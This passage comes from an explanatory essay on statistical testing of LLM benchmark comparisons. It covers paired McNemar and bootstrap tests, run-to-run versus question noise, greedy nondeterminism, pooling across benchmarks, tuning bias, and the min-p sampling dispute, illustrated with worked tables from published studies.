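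The exact test also requires a minimum lead for significance. If all b discordant questions favour the same strategy, p is 2/2^b. This gives 0.063 for five questions and 0.031 for six, so a lead of five or fewer can never be significant, however similar the strategies are. USteer beats standard decoding by four questions on AQuA with the Llama model, and by five on StrategyQA and one on AQuA with the Qwen model. A reader can tell from the published scores alone that pairing cannot make any of these three gains significant.

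### When the test and the bootstrap disagree

Wang shows algebraically that the paired bootstrap and McNemar's test (which Wang calls the "sign test") should nearly always agree. The bootstrap, which resamples the questions, gives the lead, b − c, a variance of b + c − (b − c)²/n. McNemar's test, which treats each discordant question as a fair coin toss, gives it a variance of b + c. The difference is small when the strategies are close, and it rarely matters.

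The methods can disagree close to the 5% threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a case from a public leaderboard, where two models were 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. The approximate test gave p = 0.049, the exact test gave p = 0.054, and the paired bootstrap interval included zero. These figures imply a lead of about 46 questions among roughly 550 that only one model answered correctly. The three methods handle whole numbers of questions slightly differently, which was enough here to change whether the result was significant, but the difference between 0.049 and 0.054 is too small to justify different conclusions.

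A larger disagreement usually means that the two methods were applied to different data. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote maths and science problems in emotional language and measured how much accuracy fell. A three-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 80.5% to 76.4% on 200 science questions. The bootstrap interval for the drop was −0.5 to 8.5 points, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, but McNemar's test gave 0.002. For a Gemma model on the same questions, the interval was 0.1 to 6.7 points, which only just excludes zero, but McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.001.

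Dokme and colleagues attribute the first discrepancy to McNemar's test using only discordant pairs, which they say can make it more powerful. Wang's algebra rules out this explanation, because questions on which both versions agree add no variance to the bootstrap either.

The arithmetic suggests another cause. A drop of 4.1 points on 200 questions is a net loss of about eight correct answers. Even if those eight questions were the only discordant ones, the approximate test would give p = 0.005 and the exact test 0.008, so a p-value of 0.002 must come from more than 200 pairs. Each problem had six emotional rewrites, and the test probably counted all 1,200 pairs as independent. But the six versions of a problem share its difficulty, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Counting them separately makes the p-value too small.

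The bootstrap described in *TEMPER* resamples problems rather than rewrites, so its intervals are more trustworthy here. Researchers comparing decoding strategies can make the same mistake if they sample several answers to each question and enter every answer as a separate pair. They can avoid it by averaging the answers to each question first, or by using Miller's version of the paired standard error for questions in related groups.

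### What pairing could change in the USteer results

USteer's 11-question lead over standard decoding on StrategyQA with the Llama model could come from many combinations of b and c, ranging from 11 questions fixed and none broken to 95 fixed and 84 broken. The table below shows how the conclusion depends on the number of discordant questions. The intervals use the standard error formula for b and c.

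| Discordant questions | Fixed / broken by USteer | 95% interval for the gain (points) | Approximate p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 / 0 | +2.0 to +7.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 18 / 7 | +0.6 to +9.0 | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| 27 | 19 / 8 | +0.4 to +9.2 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| 31 | 21 / 10 | +0.1 to +9.5 | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| 33 | 22 / 11 | −0.1 to +9.7 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| 109 | 60 / 49 | −4.1 to +13.7 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
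| 179 | 95 / 84 | −6.6 to +16.2 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The gain is significant under the approximate test if at most 31 of the 229 questions are discordant, meaning that only one of the two strategies answers them correctly, and under the exact test if at most 25 are. The threshold for a percentile bootstrap would fall between these, since its interval would exclude zero at 27 discordant questions but have a lower end of exactly zero at 31. If the strategies' successes were independent, about 109 questions would be discordant, and the result would match that of the unpaired test.

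The same calculation works for any two scores on one benchmark. The next table adds USteer's lead over standard decoding on CommonsenseQA and its lead over DoLa on AQuA. The second comparison had the smallest unpaired p-value of the 80 pairs in the study. The "limit" columns give the largest number of discordant questions at which the lead is still significant under each form of the test, and the last column gives the correlation at the approximate limit.

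| Comparison (Llama model) | Lead | Limit, approximate test | Limit, exact test | Expected if independent | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, USteer over standard | 11 of 229 | 31 | 25 | 109 | 0.72 |
| CommonsenseQA, USteer over standard | 38 of 1,221 | 374 | 356 | 610 | 0.39 |
| AQuA, USteer over DoLa | 20 of 254 | 104 | 94 | 117 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues do not report discordant counts, so their table is not enough to settle any of the three comparisons. For the difference on AQuA to be statistically significant, the two methods need to agree only slightly more often than chance. On CommonsenseQA they need a moderate correlation, lower than the 0.5 in Wang's rule of thumb. If that rule held, the CommonsenseQA gain of 3.1 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.9.

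The requirement is much stricter on StrategyQA, where the two strategies would have to differ in correctness on fewer than one question in seven. Wang also notes that when models score close to chance, the noise is closer to that of independent scores. That may apply here, since standard decoding scores only 8.5 points above chance.

The study's other results give mixed evidence on how often the strategies disagree. Across the four benchmarks, USteer gains 80 correct answers in total, about 50 of them in the quarter of questions where the model was least confident. If USteer rarely changes confident answers, the correlation should be high. But these are net gains, so there could be many more changes in both directions.

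The model's answers also seem easy to change. Liu and colleagues sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.2, which is low enough that the model still chose its most probable token 96% of the time. Even so, standard decoding produced an average of 1.52 different answers per question. A small change to the hidden states could plausibly alter many answers too, because one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

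A paired test would probably find the CommonsenseQA gain significant, but its result for the StrategyQA gain is hard to predict. Even a significant result on CommonsenseQA would not resolve the concern about tuning.

USteer's lead over DoLa on AQuA would probably also pass the ordinary 5% test, which allows up to 104 discordant questions for a lead of this size, but a Bonferroni correction for the study's 80 pairs lowers that limit to 34. Most of the lead comes from DoLa's poor performance, since it scores 16 questions below standard decoding.

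### Publishing question-level results

The main practical objection to this view is that readers can rarely apply it, because papers seldom publish question-level results. Liu and colleagues' code was awaiting legal and compliance review when they submitted their paper, so they had not released it. Another team could reimplement USteer and rerun the comparison, since the models and benchmarks are public, but recovering the one missing number this way would take a lot of work.

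The objection applies only to readers, because researchers who compute bootstrap intervals for two strategies on the same questions already have all the data for a paired interval. If they also reported b and c for each comparison, readers could calculate the gain, its interval and both forms of McNemar's test.

Paired comparisons are harder to report when a table has many methods. Wang points out that a paired interval applies to a pair of models, so one error bar per model cannot represent every comparison on a leaderboard. A paper that proposes one new method can reasonably report only its comparisons with each alternative. Miller suggests a supplementary table that lists, for each pair, the difference, its standard error, the 95% interval and the correlation.

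Releasing question-level results lets readers choose their own comparisons. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* does this for all 19 models it tested, so anyone can recompute its tables without running a model. Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to do the same, ideally with several answers per question so that others can separate question noise from generation noise. The files are small when they contain only ones and zeros, and they don't have to reveal the questions.

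Software can now do most of the analysis. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that takes a table of question-level results and returns the difference between two models, a bootstrap interval and a significance test in one call. Its sample output shows a difference of 3.4 points on 1,319 questions, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 6.3 and a p-value of 0.025. The library reads result files from lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, two programs for running benchmarks.

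For right-or-wrong answers, evalci offers McNemar's test and uses the exact form when fewer than 25 questions are discordant, meaning that one model is right and the other wrong. It also offers a permutation test, which works for graded scores too. This test randomly swaps the two models' results on each question and counts how often the swapped data produce a difference as large as the real one. For tables with many models, the library runs every pairwise comparison and adjusts the p-values for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas checked the permutation test against a full enumeration of the possible swaps and the other calculations against an established statistics package.

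Software cannot run a paired test if researchers have not published question-level results. Chandrahas faced this problem in a case study comparing nine language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. Only the published accuracy scores were available, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. After adjustment for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas expects a paired test would leave at most three gaps non-significant, because models tend to get the same questions wrong, but the published scores are not enough to tell which of the three would become significant.

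## The view that repeated runs on the same questions suffice

When a model samples its answers, the same strategy's score varies from run to run. Many researchers treat this variation as the main obstacle to a fair comparison, so they run each strategy several times on the same questions with different random seeds (the numbers that initialise the sampler's random choices), average the scores, and judge the uncertainty from how much the scores vary.

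*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), a study of how language models reason, follows this practice, averaging eight runs on each benchmark. The standard deviation between runs was below 5 points on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, under 2 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and below 0.5 points on the other benchmarks. The reported gains were much larger than these deviations, so the researchers called their results "statistically reliable".

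### The case for repeating runs

With K runs whose scores have a standard deviation s, the standard error of the average is

SE = s / √K

The half-width of the 95% interval is this standard error times a multiplier. With few runs, s is itself uncertain, so the multiplier is larger than 1.96. It is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval for the average of ten runs has a half-width of 3.6 points.

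Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, showed how unreliable a single run can be. They tested nine reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks, with 20 seeds per model. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Scores were least stable on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and AMC 2023, which has 40 questions worth 2.5 points each.

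The upper end of that range is probably a mistake. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and no standard deviation in the paper's main results is above 9.0. The 15-point figure may be the gap between the best and worst seeds' scores. But even a standard deviation of 5 points is as large as most of the gains that papers on decoding strategies report.

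Scores also depend on sampling settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 could shift a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p could shift it by up to 8. In their experiments, higher temperatures gave better peak scores but less stable ones. They advise tuning these settings for each model and averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

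Repeated runs showed that several claims were doubtful. Open-RS is a set of models trained further with reinforcement learning, and its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, the original model scored 28.7% and the first Open-RS model 28.9%.

Ten runs may still be too few for a test of 30 questions. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, warn that two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME. They used 50 to 64 runs for AIME 2025. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, 64 runs reduce the half-width of the 95% confidence interval to about 1.2 points.

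*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to reasoning strategies, including step-by-step prompting, voting among several answers and searching through a tree of partial solutions. It ran each of ten strategies 30 times on each of six tasks, using one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. On one task, the best strategy outscored its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a researcher who ran each strategy once could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

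They also measured how the intervals narrow as runs accumulate. The median 95% interval for a strategy was about 5 points wide with three runs, 2.3 with ten and 1.7 with thirty. Going from three runs to ten therefore cut the width by more than half, while going from ten to thirty cut it by only about 0.6 points.

The word "bootstrap" can cause confusion because papers use it differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues use "bootstrapping" to mean averaging several runs. Potatmitis and colleagues redraw runs with replacement, which is the usual sense of the word. Liu and colleagues redraw questions for their greedy results. A reader who sees "95% bootstrap interval" in a table still needs to find out what the researchers redrew.

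### Two intervals for the same gain

The USteer study contains both kinds of interval for one model on one benchmark. Liu and colleagues ran the Llama model on CommonsenseQA with greedy decoding and also with sampling, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. The table below shows both sets of results. Scores and gains are in percentage points, and the interval for each gain combines the two published half-widths, treating the scores as independent.

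| Decoding | Source of the interval | Standard | USteer | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Redrawn questions | 50.94 ± 2.78 | 54.05 ± 2.78 | 3.1 | −0.8 to +7.0 |
| Temperature 0.2 | Five runs | 50.38 ± 0.46 | 53.55 ± 0.38 | 3.2 | +2.6 to +3.8 |
| Temperature 0.5 | Five runs | 50.22 ± 0.29 | 52.22 ± 0.42 | 2.0 | +1.5 to +2.5 |
| Temperature 0.8 | Five runs | 47.83 ± 0.32 | 50.37 ± 0.19 | 2.5 | +2.2 to +2.9 |
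| Temperature 1.0 | Five runs | 45.44 ± 0.38 | 48.78 ± 0.32 | 3.3 | +2.8 to +3.8 |

The gain is almost the same under greedy decoding as at temperature 0.2, but the scores' confidence intervals are six to seven times wider under greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues call the sampled gains statistically significant because the intervals do not overlap "in most settings" (they are separate in all four). They say the intervals prevent a conclusive claim about the greedy gain.

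Both statements can be correct. The five-run intervals show how much the average score would change if someone reran the same 1,221 questions with new seeds, and they support the claim that USteer improves the model's accuracy on those questions. The greedy intervals show how much the score might change with a different set of 1,221 questions of the same kind, so they bear on whether USteer would help on new questions, where the evidence is weaker.

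Liu and colleagues do not say how they calculated the five-run intervals. The right multiplier for five runs is 2.78, so if they used 1.96, the intervals should be about 40% wider. Even then, the intervals would not overlap at any temperature, so the conclusion about these 1,221 questions would still hold.

The widths are not very informative, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be half the true one, or one and a half times as large. Under standard decoding, the average number of different answers per question rises from 1.52 at temperature 0.2 to 2.37 at temperature 1.0. The scores should then vary more too, but the half-width falls from 0.46 points to 0.38.

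Wang shows that question-level results give a much better estimate from the same runs. The method measures how much the answers to each question vary and then averages over questions. If p̂ᵢ is the share of K runs in which the model answers question i correctly, the standard error over reruns is

SE = √( average of [K/(K − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)] / (nK) )

where n is the number of questions. In Wang's simulation, with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimated from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated question by question. The improvement comes from having 100 small measurements of the noise instead of one measurement based on five numbers. Both methods still measure generation noise alone.

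The sampled results also show why comparisons need matched settings. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered standard decoding's score by 4.9 points, more than USteer gained at any temperature. As a result, standard decoding at 0.2 beats USteer at 1.0. Running five seeds would make that result look very certain, even though it would mostly reflect the choice of temperature.

### The missing question noise

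Wang objects that running a model repeatedly on the same questions can never reveal question noise, because the questions do not change. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for publishing confidence intervals that cover only the variation between runs.

With the Qwen model, USteer beats standard decoding by one question out of 254 on AQuA. If greedy decoding gives the same answers every time, five runs will produce five identical scores and an interval of zero width. Anyone relying on repeated runs alone would then have to call this lead statistically certain.

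The same thing happens with sampling if there are enough runs. On a test of 30 questions where single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, a thousand runs would give a half-width of 0.3 points. The researchers would know the model's average score on those 30 questions very precisely, but the extra runs would not add any questions to the test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a Qwen mathematics model trained further with reinforcement learning, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, it averaged 30.7% over ten runs, against 20.7% for the original model. Based on the variation between runs, the 95% interval for that ten-point gain is roughly 7 to 13 points. On the 2025 problems, LIMR scored 7.8% and the original model 8.7%. Another method, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 problems and 0.1 on the 2025 problems.

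Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting, meaning that the methods had adapted too closely to the older problems. Chance could also have contributed, because ten points on a 30-question test is only three questions. Redrawing the questions would have allowed for chance but not for overfitting, and the interval from repeated runs allowed for neither.

How much this objection matters depends on the size of the two kinds of noise. Wang accepts that variation between runs is an adequate guide when generation noise is much larger than question noise. In one example, researchers started two versions of a model from the same point in training and tested both on the same 500 coding tasks as training continued. Version B stayed ahead throughout, but a paired bootstrap over tasks gave a difference of only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96. When Wang averaged each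 task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and then redrew the tasks, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. The extra runs helped, but the interval still came from redrawing the tasks.

### When the fixed questions are the target

Defenders of repeated runs can reply that a wider population of questions is not always relevant. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

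The study evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The announcement also states that the ordinary standard error, calculated from the spread of results across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. A researcher who cares only about a fixed set of questions would overstate the uncertainty by using it.

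In several situations, the right thing to measure is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions. One of Wang's examples is a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object that the sample size was one. A team trying to reproduce a published score also needs the same questions, since a different set could produce a different score even if the original result was sound. So does an engineer checking whether a software update has changed a model's performance on a standard test. In these cases, the variation between runs is the only relevant noise, so an interval based on repeated runs is correct.

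Decoding strategies, though, are usually meant for new questions. The sampled USteer results are good evidence that the greedy gain on CommonsenseQA was not a fluke of one set of outputs, but they are not enough to show that the gain would carry over to new questions.

### Combining runs and questions

Researchers who have run each strategy several times can account for both kinds of noise without running the model again. For each question, they average each strategy's results across its runs and take the difference between the two averages. They then resample the questions with replacement, as in the paired bootstrap for single runs. Liu and colleagues would need only the question-level results from their existing runs.

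Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, tested a contrastive decoding method that shortens a model's reasoning. They ran every problem with three seeds and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals over problems for the change in length. Across 528 problems, the method removed 31% of the reasoning tokens. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and AI reasoning on 37 questions, combines uncertainty from run variability, the limited number of questions, and the small sample of human participants, treating the first two as separate sources. The best estimate put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with a 95% interval from the 86th to the 100th.

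Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that counting every answer from every run as an independent result gives the wrong interval for either target. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. This produced 495 results per model, but on average a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, so the results were far from independent. The same mistake probably distorted the tests in *TEMPER*.

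The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, because it counted 99 problems as 495. It was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems, because it included differences in difficulty between problems as noise. The correct interval for new problems is therefore roughly four times as wide as the one for the fixed set, even with five runs per problem.

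Zhou and colleagues then compared the models by resampling problems, using the same sample of problems for every model, and resampling runs within each problem. They could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking at the 95% level. For the median model on this benchmark, unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14%.

### What greedy decoding removes

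Liu and colleagues describe greedy decoding as deterministic, with no variation across repeated runs. In practice, as Indeed warned in its post, hardware and batching can still change the output.

Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order partly according to the size of the calculation, which depends on how many requests the computer processes together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may change.

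*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two greedy runs diverging on the same question. In one run, the model assigned 49.75% probability to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In the other, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt under five batch conditions. When the model processed eight copies of the prompt together, the output first differed from the single-prompt output at token 58. The outputs under the other conditions, including batches of 32 and 128 copies, matched the single-prompt output. The test shows that batch size can change a greedy answer, but one prompt is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

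Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models of seven or eight billion parameters under 12 configurations, varying the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's score had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 and 1.04 points on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The scores of the two models that did not produce long chains of reasoning varied less, with standard deviations of just under 2 points on AIME and just under 1 on MATH500.

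Using 32-bit numbers removed almost all of this variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting either a single greedy run calculated in 32 bits or several sampled runs with error bars. Their software stores the model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but calculates in 32. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes another solution, software that produces identical outputs regardless of batch size.

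People who use a model through a company's servers usually cannot control these details. Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores at temperature 0 varied about as much between runs as scores at 0.7, and in some cases more. Hardware may not be the only cause, because some of the reasoning strategies they tested also involve random choices.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 when they ran the same model on five computer clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Some of that gap may be generation noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five separate ten-run averages would typically differ by more than 4 points on identical hardware.

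The effect is probably small for USteer because the answers in the sampling experiment averaged about 35 tokens, which leaves far fewer chances to diverge than a reasoning chain of thousands. Even so, one or two changed answers could erase the one-question lead on AQuA.

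## The view that small gains across several benchmarks add up

USteer scores higher than standard decoding in all eight comparisons in the main results, which cover four benchmarks with each of two models. One of these leads, on AQuA, is a single question and means very little alone. But a method with no real effect should score lower about half the time, so readers who check each interval separately and find eight unproven differences may be missing a pattern that counts as evidence.

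### Counting wins

The sign test counts how many comparisons each strategy wins, regardless of the size of each lead. It applies the coin-toss reasoning of McNemar's test to whole comparisons instead of individual questions. If two strategies are equally good, the probability that the same one wins all eight comparisons is 2/2⁸, or 0.008.

The sign test, like the exact form of McNemar's test, cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six results. With one model on four benchmarks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so the case for USteer depends on combining models. Liu and colleagues also tested two larger models, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B. USteer beat standard decoding in seven of those eight comparisons and tied in the other, which was on AQuA. The sign test drops ties, so the combined record is 15 wins out of 15, which gives a p-value of 0.00006.

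These p-values assume that the comparisons are independent, but every model answered the same questions. If a benchmark happened to contain many questions that suit steering, several models could gain from it. In the worst case, the models would always agree, and the eight comparisons would count as only four, with a p-value of 0.125. The correct value is probably closer to 0.008, because although two models may find the same questions hard, difficulty cancels out when each model is compared with itself. The leads are correlated only if steering corrects and spoils answers to the same questions in both models.

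The sign test gives much less support to the claim that USteer is better than other steering methods. USteer beats ITI, the strongest of those methods overall, in six of the eight main comparisons (p = 0.29).

### Adding up the questions

Pooling uses the size of each lead as well as its direction. Suppose several benchmarks each show a lead about as large as its standard error. The total lead grows in proportion to the number of benchmarks, but its standard error grows only with the square root of that number, because independent errors partly cancel. Four leads of 1.1 standard errors each, none of them significant, combine into a total lead of 2.2 standard errors, which is significant.

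For independent scores, the calculation is

z = Σ(Bⱼ − Aⱼ) / √( Σ nⱼ[aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) + bⱼ(1 − bⱼ)] )

where Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two strategies' numbers of correct answers on benchmark j, aⱼ and bⱼ are their accuracies, and nⱼ is the number of questions. The total lead is significant at the 5% level if z exceeds 1.96. The table below applies this to all four models. Together the benchmarks contain 3,023 questions.

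| Model | USteer's lead on CSQA, StrategyQA, GSM8K, AQuA | Total lead | Gain (points) | 95% interval | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38, 11, 27, 4 | 80 | 2.6 | +0.2 to +5.1 | 2.1 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 18, 5, 14, 1 | 38 | 1.3 | −0.8 to +3.4 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 10, 7, 3, 5 | 25 | 0.8 | −0.9 to +2.5 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 5, 1, 6, 0 | 12 | 0.4 | −1.2 to +2.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

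With the Llama model, the intervals for USteer and standard decoding overlap on every benchmark, yet the pooled gain is significant even when the test treats the two strategies' results as independent. If their results on the same questions had a correlation of 0.5, z would rise to about 3.0. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, z would rise to about 1.7, still below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

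The gain shrinks as the models get stronger. For the largest model, Liu and colleagues attribute this to limited room for improvement. The arithmetic supports their explanation, because the net gain is a fairly steady share of the questions that standard decoding got wrong (4.7%, 5.2%, 5.8% and 3.5%), even though the models' accuracy ranges from 43% to 89%. This pattern is easier to explain by a small real effect than by luck, but the three Qwen results are too noisy to establish it.

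Pooling the questions gives large benchmarks more influence. CSQA and GSM8K contain 84% of the questions and account for 65 of the Llama model's 80 extra correct answers. Without CSQA, z falls to 1.5. Weighting the four benchmarks equally gives a larger average gain, 2.9 percentage points, but z is only 1.7 because the small benchmarks add a lot of noise. Both methods are reasonable, but only one gives a significant result, so researchers should choose between them before seeing the scores.

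### How the steering strength was chosen

The tuning of USteer is a more serious problem for both calculations. Liu and colleagues tried steering strengths from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and chose one for each benchmark using a validation set. They do not say which questions were in that set, so it may have included some of the scored questions on every benchmark except GSM8K.

The possibility matters because choosing the best of several settings on the scored questions makes a useless method look good. If none of the nine strengths has any real effect and each only changes some answers at random, standard decoding has a one in ten chance of scoring highest. The best setting on each benchmark would therefore beat it about 90% of the time. The chance of winning all eight comparisons this way would be 0.9⁸, or 43%, whereas a single setting fixed in advance would win all eight once in 256 attempts.

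Pooling has the same weakness. If the per-question results of any two settings had a correlation of 0.5, the best of nine settings with no real advantage would still beat standard decoding by an average of about 18 questions on CSQA with the Llama model. Across the four benchmarks, this lead from chance would average about 52 questions, well over half of the observed lead of 80.

Both figures are probably too high. Neighbouring steering strengths should produce similar answers, so nine settings offer fewer than nine independent chances. On CSQA and GSM8K, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy changed smoothly with steering strength and that a broad range of values beat standard decoding. One lucky setting would not produce that result, but chance could still affect many settings together because they share the same questions and baseline score.

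Another of their experiments suggests a smaller bonus from picking the best setting. They steered the lower, middle or upper layers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on StrategyQA and reported the best of nine strengths each time. The leads over standard decoding were one, two and two questions. If the settings' results had a correlation of 0.5, chance alone would typically have produced a lead of about seven questions, so the results must be more correlated than that, unless steering lowered accuracy. But leads this small are not evidence that steering helps at any depth, which the experiment was supposed to show.

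The search also went beyond the nine values. For the Llama model on AQuA, a finer search gave a strength of 0.03. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strengths were 0.7, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.5. Liu and colleagues describe no comparable search for DoLa, ITI or TruthX. Standard greedy decoding has nothing to tune, but the other methods do. A method tuned for each benchmark has an advantage over one run on default settings.

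Choosing a single strength for each model on training questions, then scoring USteer once on each benchmark, would remove most of this doubt. The sign test and the pooled test could then be interpreted in the usual way.

### Min-p sampling

The dispute over min-p sampling, another decoding strategy, shows how much tuning and pooling can affect a conclusion. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Turning Up the Heat*. The user sets a base value, usually 0.05 or 0.1, and the method samples only from tokens whose probability is at least that fraction of the most likely token's probability.

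In their example, the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p with a base value of 0.1 sets the threshold at 8% and keeps only the first. If the leading token has a probability of only 10%, the threshold falls to 1% and min-p keeps many more tokens. Min-p is meant to allow high temperatures, which make text more varied, without keeping tokens that make it incoherent.

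The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its central table reports accuracy on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The figures below are percentages for Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
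| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p wins eight of these ten comparisons, loses one and ties one, which gives p = 0.039 on a sign test. This seems to support the paper's claim of "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures", but the results depend on temperature. At temperatures of 1.5 and above, min-p often wins by a margin large enough to be clear without a significance test. At 0.7, where both methods score highest, the differences are less than a point and go in opposite directions.

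Min-p's high-temperature wins also occur at accuracies nobody would choose. On GSM8K, the same model scores 39.4% with greedy decoding, more than twice the 18.4% it scores with min-p at a temperature of 1.5. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so min-p leads by a lot at temperatures 2.0 and 3.0 because it stays near chance while top-p falls far below it.

### Tuning every sampler equally

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) asked whether min-p would still perform best if every sampler's settings were tuned with equal effort. The project began with a Stanford student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. According to Schaeffer's (2025) blog post of the same title, the student had concluded that the samplers were all about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

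They ran GSM8K on nine models, each with and without training to follow instructions. They compared min-p with top-p, top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens) and basic sampling, which discards no tokens. They ran each sampler at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and tested six values of each sampler's own setting, except for basic sampling, which has none. This makes 589 combinations per model. They ran each combination with three random seeds and averaged the results. Including a later rerun, the work took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips.

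The number of combinations matters because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If equally good settings produce independent scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two will be 0.6 points above the true value on average. The best of nine will be 1.5 points above it, the best of 20 will be 1.9, and the best of 100 will be 2.5. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and two of an old one can therefore expect a lead of 1.3 points even if the methods are equally good.

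Schaeffer and colleagues controlled for this by randomly drawing the same number of settings, from 1 to 100, for each sampler and recording the best score. They repeated each draw 150 times and averaged the results. The choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions, and top-p did better for the other three.

Another comparison subtracts the best score of any other sampler from min-p's best score. This puts min-p at a disadvantage, because each sampler gets the same number of draws, so the three other samplers together get three times as many as min-p. If all four were equally good, min-p would usually come out slightly behind. Comparing min-p with each sampler separately avoids this problem and gives better evidence.

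When Schaeffer and colleagues shared their results, the developers of min-p objected that the prompts used a format meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer's team had copied the command from the developers' public notebook, but they repeated the experiment with the standard format. The results barely changed, except that min-p now scored higher for two of 12 models, which Schaeffer identifies as the instruction-tuned 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2.

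The experiment is strong evidence against a general advantage for min-p on GSM8K. It does not show that the samplers are equivalent, because the critics did not set an equivalence margin or report an interval for the difference. They also did not run GPQA, so they left half of the benchmark claim untested. They write that more research would be needed to confirm that all samplers perform about equally well after equal tuning.

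### The best of many runs

Nguyen and colleagues also claim that min-p can beat greedy decoding, and cite a table comparing each model's greedy score with the best score they found. The largest gain is on GPQA with the three-billion-parameter Llama model, where greedy decoding scored 27.2% and min-p scored 32.4% with a base value of 0.05 and a temperature of 1.0.

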